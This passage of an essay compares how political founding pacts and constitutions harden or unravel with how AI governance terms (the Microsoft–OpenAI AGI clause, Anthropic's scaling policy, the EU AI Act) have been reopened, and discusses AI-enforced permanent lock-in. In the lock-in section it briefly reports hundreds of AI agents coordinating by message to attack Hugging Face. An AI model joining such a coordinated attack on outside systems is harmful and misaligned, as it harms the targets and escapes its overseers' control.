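These sums ignore interest and assume that both sides know which of them will grow stronger. In 2026, neither a government nor a developer could be sure, because rivals might catch up with the developer or the government might learn to do without it.

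Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in an article on what happens to dictators after they step down, cite Fearon's similar argument that a minority expecting to lose power may prefer to fight for autonomy now, because nobody will be able to enforce a power-sharing constitution later. They also cite the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who doubted for the same reason that pacts explained most transitions to democracy. Much of Albertus and Menaldo's work responds to that doubt, since they find that people leaving power have often managed to protect themselves for decades.

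### How terms harden

Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, list the tools that outgoing rulers write into constitutions, including appointed legislators, electoral systems that favor their allies, legal immunity, friendly constitutional courts and supermajority thresholds for any change. A supermajority rule favors whoever likes the existing terms. If changing them takes two-thirds of a 100-member chamber, 34 members can block the other 66.

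Chile had several of these tools at once. General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote the 1980 constitution. When elected politicians took over in 1990, the winning coalition held 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but nine appointed senators gave the right a majority. Abolishing the appointed seats required a supermajority in the same Senate, which agreed to it only in 2005. By then, center-left presidents had influenced some of the appointments, so the right had less reason to defend the seats.

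In 2019, mass protests pushed Chile's politicians into offering a vote on whether to write a new constitution, and 78 percent of voters said yes. Voters then rejected two very different drafts, in 2022 and 2023, so Chile still has the 1980 constitution, heavily amended. The protesters had enough leverage to reopen the terms, but Chileans could not agree on what should replace them.

Albertus and Menaldo describe successful constitutional overhauls as hard-fought and rare. One moment they examine is the former dictator's death, after which his allies lose a protector. Their earlier article, *Gaming Democracy* (2014), used data from 1972 to 2008 to study when democracy leads to more redistribution. According to its findings, as reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, redistribution rose only where elites had been weak during the transition, and it rose more where the new democracy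 wrote its own constitution instead of keeping the one the elites had left. But when elites are weak, it is easier both to discard their constitution and to tax them, so the new constitution may explain only part of the increase.

Groups that benefit from an arrangement will also defend it. Albertus and Menaldo argue that South Africa's new black elite became more interested in protecting its own position than in spreading wealth. The AI agreements of 2026 could gain defenders in the same way. The outside auditors that the six Accord companies must hire would lose business if a public inspectorate replaced them, and Samsung's memory workers now earn bonuses from the building boom.

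Investment also hardens terms, because companies build on the assumption that a rule will last. A data center takes years to pay for itself, so an owner who planned around a state's tax breaks or a light federal rule will demand compensation or delay when a legislature tries to change those terms. The same effect can help a public. Once a company has redesigned its products to comply with a strict law, it has less reason to fight the law and some reason to want competitors to face it too.

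### Venezuela, Colombia and Poland

Three Venezuelan parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo in October 1958, nine months after the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fell. They promised to respect the result of the coming election, share cabinet posts and carry out a common program. They left out the Communists, who had helped bring down the dictator. One of the parties left the government in 1960, but the other two, Acción Democrática and COPEI, won every presidential election between them through 1988. Oil revenue paid for jobs and subsidies that kept many people attached to the two parties.

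When Venezuela's oil revenue fell, the parties had less to offer. Riots over austerity and higher bus fares broke out in February 1989, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) explains that he could not use the normal amendment procedure because the legislature opposed him, so he oversaw the writing of a new constitution in 1999, which lengthened the president's term. Chávez, who had never been part of the two-party arrangement, ended it after about forty years.

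Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives made a much more detailed bargain, the National Front, after a civil conflict between their supporters had killed around 200,000 people. Voters approved the core of it in a plebiscite in December 1957. The two parties would divide seats in Congress and public posts equally, and most legislation would need a two-thirds majority. They also agreed to alternate the presidency, and a 1959 amendment fixed this arrangement until 1974. The plebiscite also provided that only Congress could amend the constitution from then on, which ruled out amendment by plebiscite, the method the parties had just used.

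The two parties dismantled much of this themselves. A 1968 reform eased the two-thirds rule and set dates for ending the equal division of seats, and in 1974 the parties competed for the presidency again. But they continued to share government until 1986.

Everyone else had little legal access to power. When the former dictator Gustavo Rojas Pinilla narrowly lost the 1970 presidential election, many of his supporters believed the government had stolen it, and some later founded a guerrilla group, M-19. In 1990, students asked voters to add an unofficial ballot paper calling for a constituent assembly. The Supreme Court let a formal vote go ahead despite the 1957 rule. M-19, which had just disarmed, won 19 of the 70 elected seats in the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution.

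Poland's agreement broke down fastest. At the Round Table talks, which ended in April 1989, the communist government and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to reserve 65 percent of the seats in the lower house, 299 of 460, for the communists and their allies. Solidarity could compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. In June it won all 161 of those lower-house seats and 99 of the Senate seats.

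The communists still had their quota of seats, but they had counted on allies to fill it, and their own party held only 173. Two small parties, with 76 and 27 seats, had obeyed the communists for decades but now sided with Solidarity. Together the three held 264 seats, well over half. In August, Poland got a prime minister from the opposition. The quota was meant for one election only, and in 1991 Poles elected a lower house without reserved seats.

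Colombia's legal guarantees lasted while the two parties still wanted them. Poland's quota of seats was equally explicit, but it could not bind the members who filled them. In both Venezuela and Colombia, people shut out of the founding agreement eventually forced a new constitution, but only after decades in which some of them took up arms. Publics that lost much of their leverage during an AI transition might not be able to do the same.

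### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues studied a much larger set of cases, 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, and estimated how the risk of replacement changed with age and circumstances. The mean lifespan was 17 years. About 7 percent ended before age two, half ended by age 18, and only 19 percent reached 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a similar figure, with half lasting more than 19 years.

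In their theory, an ambitious president who finds the constitution inconvenient can respect it, change it by its own procedure, or get rid of it. Courts rarely have the force to stop a determined president, so other politicians and citizens must resist together, and each hesitates unless the others will join in. A written rule helps because it lets everyone know what counts as a violation. Clear terms on AI would help in the same way. The White House Accord's standard, that a model should behave "as intended", gives outsiders almost no basis for agreeing that it has been violated.

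Elkins and colleagues estimated how easily politicians could amend each constitution, based on its procedures. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also tended to last longer if a court could interpret them, probably because judges can adapt old wording. Longer texts lasted slightly longer too, which surprised the researchers, who had expected detail to make a constitution rigid.

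A later version of their theory, in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), names flexibility, inclusion and specificity as the features that help constitutions last. The US Constitution has lasted with little of any of them, and Elkins and colleagues compare it to a woman who lived to 122 despite smoking and eating chocolate. Norway's constitution fits the theory better, having lasted since 1814 through 316 amendments in 67 different years, according to an account of Ginsburg and Melton's work by The Local, an English-language news site.

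Flexible constitutions last longer partly because powerful people can amend them to get what they want. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended term limits and ran again, so the constitutions survived. In Peru and Venezuela, where legislatures blocked this route, Alberto Fujimori and Chávez replaced the whole constitution. A constitution's survival is therefore weak evidence that it protected anyone.

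Amendments usually change a constitution less than replacement does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. After a year of amendments, a constitution correlated at 0.98 with its earlier version, while a replacement correlated at only 0.53 with its predecessor. For a public that has won some protection, frequent small changes may be safer than a rigid text that somebody eventually replaces. The danger is that small changes add up, as in South Korea, where politicians have repeatedly rewritten the constitution through formal amendments.

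All these results compare countries that differ in many other ways. Stable countries may find it easier both to agree on flexible rules and to keep their constitutions, though the study controls for wealth, ethnic division, wars and coups. Unlike constitutions, founding terms for AI are not contained in a single document, and a developer can leave a voluntary accord without replacing anything else.

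### What has happened to AI terms so far

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The license would not cover AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This exclusion mattered to the public because it gave a nonprofit a way to keep its most powerful systems from an investor.

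The arrangement needed a test for when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) traces the wording through several versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, news reports described a 2023 agreement that changed the test from what the systems could do to how much money they could make. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

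The October 2025 version gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. But it also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so most of the original protection was already gone (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

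On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement did not mention the AGI clause, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that it was dead.

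OpenAI's better alternatives to a deal with Microsoft explain much of this. Once OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, the companies went through nearly a year of difficult talks before the October agreement, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI was already working with Oracle and SoftBank on new data centers. By April it also had deals with the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, so permission to sell its products everywhere partly confirmed what it was already arranging. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025.

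The current terms may last longer. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026, nearly 11 percent of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That total includes cloud services and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft also owned about 24 percent of OpenAI, so it gained from OpenAI's growth even where the contract gave it less.

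Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made alone, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety rules. Under a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to reports by Semafor and the newsletter Transformer. On the same day, Hegseth threatened Anthropic over its limits on military use, but it kept them. This difference fits the company's incentives, since pausing alone does more damage as rivals catch up, while Anthropic could afford to lose one customer.

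In Europe, companies had asked for a pause in the AI Act before its main duties began. Duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Duties on AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The reopening also strengthened the act by adding a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent.

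| Terms | What changed | Who reopened them | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | Rights and payments no longer depend on AGI | The two companies | Neither company has reported consulting the public |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic's board; no outsider had to consent |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start 12 to 16 months later | The European Commission, after companies asked for delay | Parliament and member governments voted, and civil society groups and unions objected |

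In all of these cases, the change helped a company that had a duty under the old terms. Only the EU's procedure required the consent of elected officials. Somebody reopened the terms in each case, so these cases can't show how often AI terms last. Hollywood's actors renewed their contract and strengthened its AI rules in the same year. They could do so because the contract had an end date and the union was still organized when that date arrived.

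### Could AI make terms permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could end this history of agreements coming undone. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values or rules and to run institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They don't argue that anyone should do this or probably will.

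The argument relies on how people have undone hardened terms in the past. Founders die, their successors want other things, officials stop cooperating, and outsiders grow strong enough to overturn the arrangement. Poland's communists lost power when their allies changed sides. An institution made of AI systems could avoid most of this. It could store its instructions digitally without loss, and train new systems to follow them or restore old ones from backup. Many copies could check one another, and none would need to retire. Its goals could include a faithful model of what the founders meant, so it could apply old instructions to new circumstances.

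Checking copies against one another is powerful if the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and the institution does whatever most of them recommend. With three copies, the chance that a majority is wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

With five copies it is about 0.00001. But copies of the same model share its flaws, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Hundreds of agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages, which is a warning about this. An institution could use models with different training, but it would then have to decide what to do when they gave different answers about what the founders wanted.

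Permanence also requires three conditions at once. The AI systems must be able to do everything the institution depends on, including repairing and defending machines. Their makers must know how to give them lasting goals, and by 2026 nobody had shown how to do this. And the institution must be strong enough that no rival can overpower it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. That would be a remarkable agreement, given that Washington and Beijing had produced no written rule on military AI by December 2026.

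The founders would also have to want permanent terms. A government that expects to be weaker later might want them, but one unsure of its future position would be giving up its chance to correct mistakes. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. If those detailed rules had been impossible to change, they would have been absurd within a century. Founders could instead protect a few general aims, but then the systems that interpret those aims would hold most of the power.

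Holden Karnofsky, who made a related argument that this century could determine the very long-run future, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He called his original treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

A ruler with automated police, or a group of companies that controlled nearly all advanced chips, might keep favorable terms for thirty years without any of the technology that a million-year institution would need. That would outlast the working lives of most people who objected. Chip controls could also make terms harder to change, though to a lesser degree. If a treaty required hardware that blocked forbidden training, changing the rule might mean replacing the chips as well as amending the treaty.

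Enforcement of this kind could also help publics. Citizens would have a reason to trust a promised dividend from AI profits if the developer could not override the system that paid it. But somebody must build and maintain that system, and citizens would have to be able to check that it had no hidden exception.

### Ways to keep terms open

Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and later ratification differ mainly in who benefits from deadlock. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, so deadlock helps the rule's opponents. A scheduled review requires the parties to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force if they do nothing, so deadlock helps its supporters. Later ratification lets temporary terms take effect now but requires a legislature or the voters to approve them afterwards.

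| Method | What happens if nobody can agree | Whom deadlock helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Whoever would prefer to have no rule |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Whoever likes the rule as it is |
| Later ratification | It depends on what the temporary terms provide | Whoever wrote that part of them |

Sunset clauses do not guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider a law. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave American investigators new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the others, including the one the government used to collect phone records in bulk, until they lapsed in 2020. By 2006, agencies were using the powers and could argue that losing them would be dangerous. Still, Congress would probably have debated them less without an expiry date.

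The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a deadline can give weaker parties leverage. The treaty took effect in 1970 and provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for promises from the nuclear powers, including a ban on nuclear tests by the following year. States signed a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Review conferences still take place every five years, but the non-nuclear states can no longer let the treaty expire, so they have much less to bargain with.

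The shifting-power example suggests choosing these methods clause by clause. A public that expects its leverage to fall should want its protections to continue by default, with reviews, and its concessions to expire. A three-year limit on federal preemption would fit this approach if audits and reporting duties were permanent. Developers that expect to gain strength would want permanent preemption and temporary duties. The White House Accord left later legislation open but set no date for it, so inaction favors the companies.

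Fixed dates also depend on technology changing at a fairly steady pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a three-year sunset clause would cover thirty years of change at the old pace. Legislatures and voters would not speed up as much. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, would be feasible only if people worked on them beforehand.

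One remedy is to tie reviews to events as well as dates. Terms could require a vote within 90 days if AI systems began to do most of a developer's research without supervision, or if a model broke into outside systems. The trigger in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract depended on a definition of AGI that the parties kept changing until they removed the trigger's effect. A trigger would therefore need a measure that outsiders could check and that the companies could not amend by themselves.

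Ratification gives a broader group the final word, but its effect depends largely on what happens after a no vote. Elkins and colleagues found that public ratification helped constitutions last in democracies but not in dictatorships. Most Chilean voters wanted to replace Pinochet's heavily amended constitution, but it stayed in place after they rejected two new drafts. A no vote on temporary AI terms should therefore not leave them in force forever. It could instead require an elected body to write a new draft by a deadline.

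Whether rival political forces have to agree on the terms may also matter more than whether citizens draft them. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues that civil liberties and limits on government improve most when representatives of several political forces adopt a constitution together. Power is then spread widely enough for opposition parties to use the rules afterwards. This is in some tension with the finding by Eisenstadt and colleagues that early public participation predicts more democracy, though they measure a country's level of democracy, while the 2018 paper emphasizes the liberal part of it. A legislature with a real opposition could combine both approaches by holding public hearings before drafting and requiring votes from more than one party to pass the terms.
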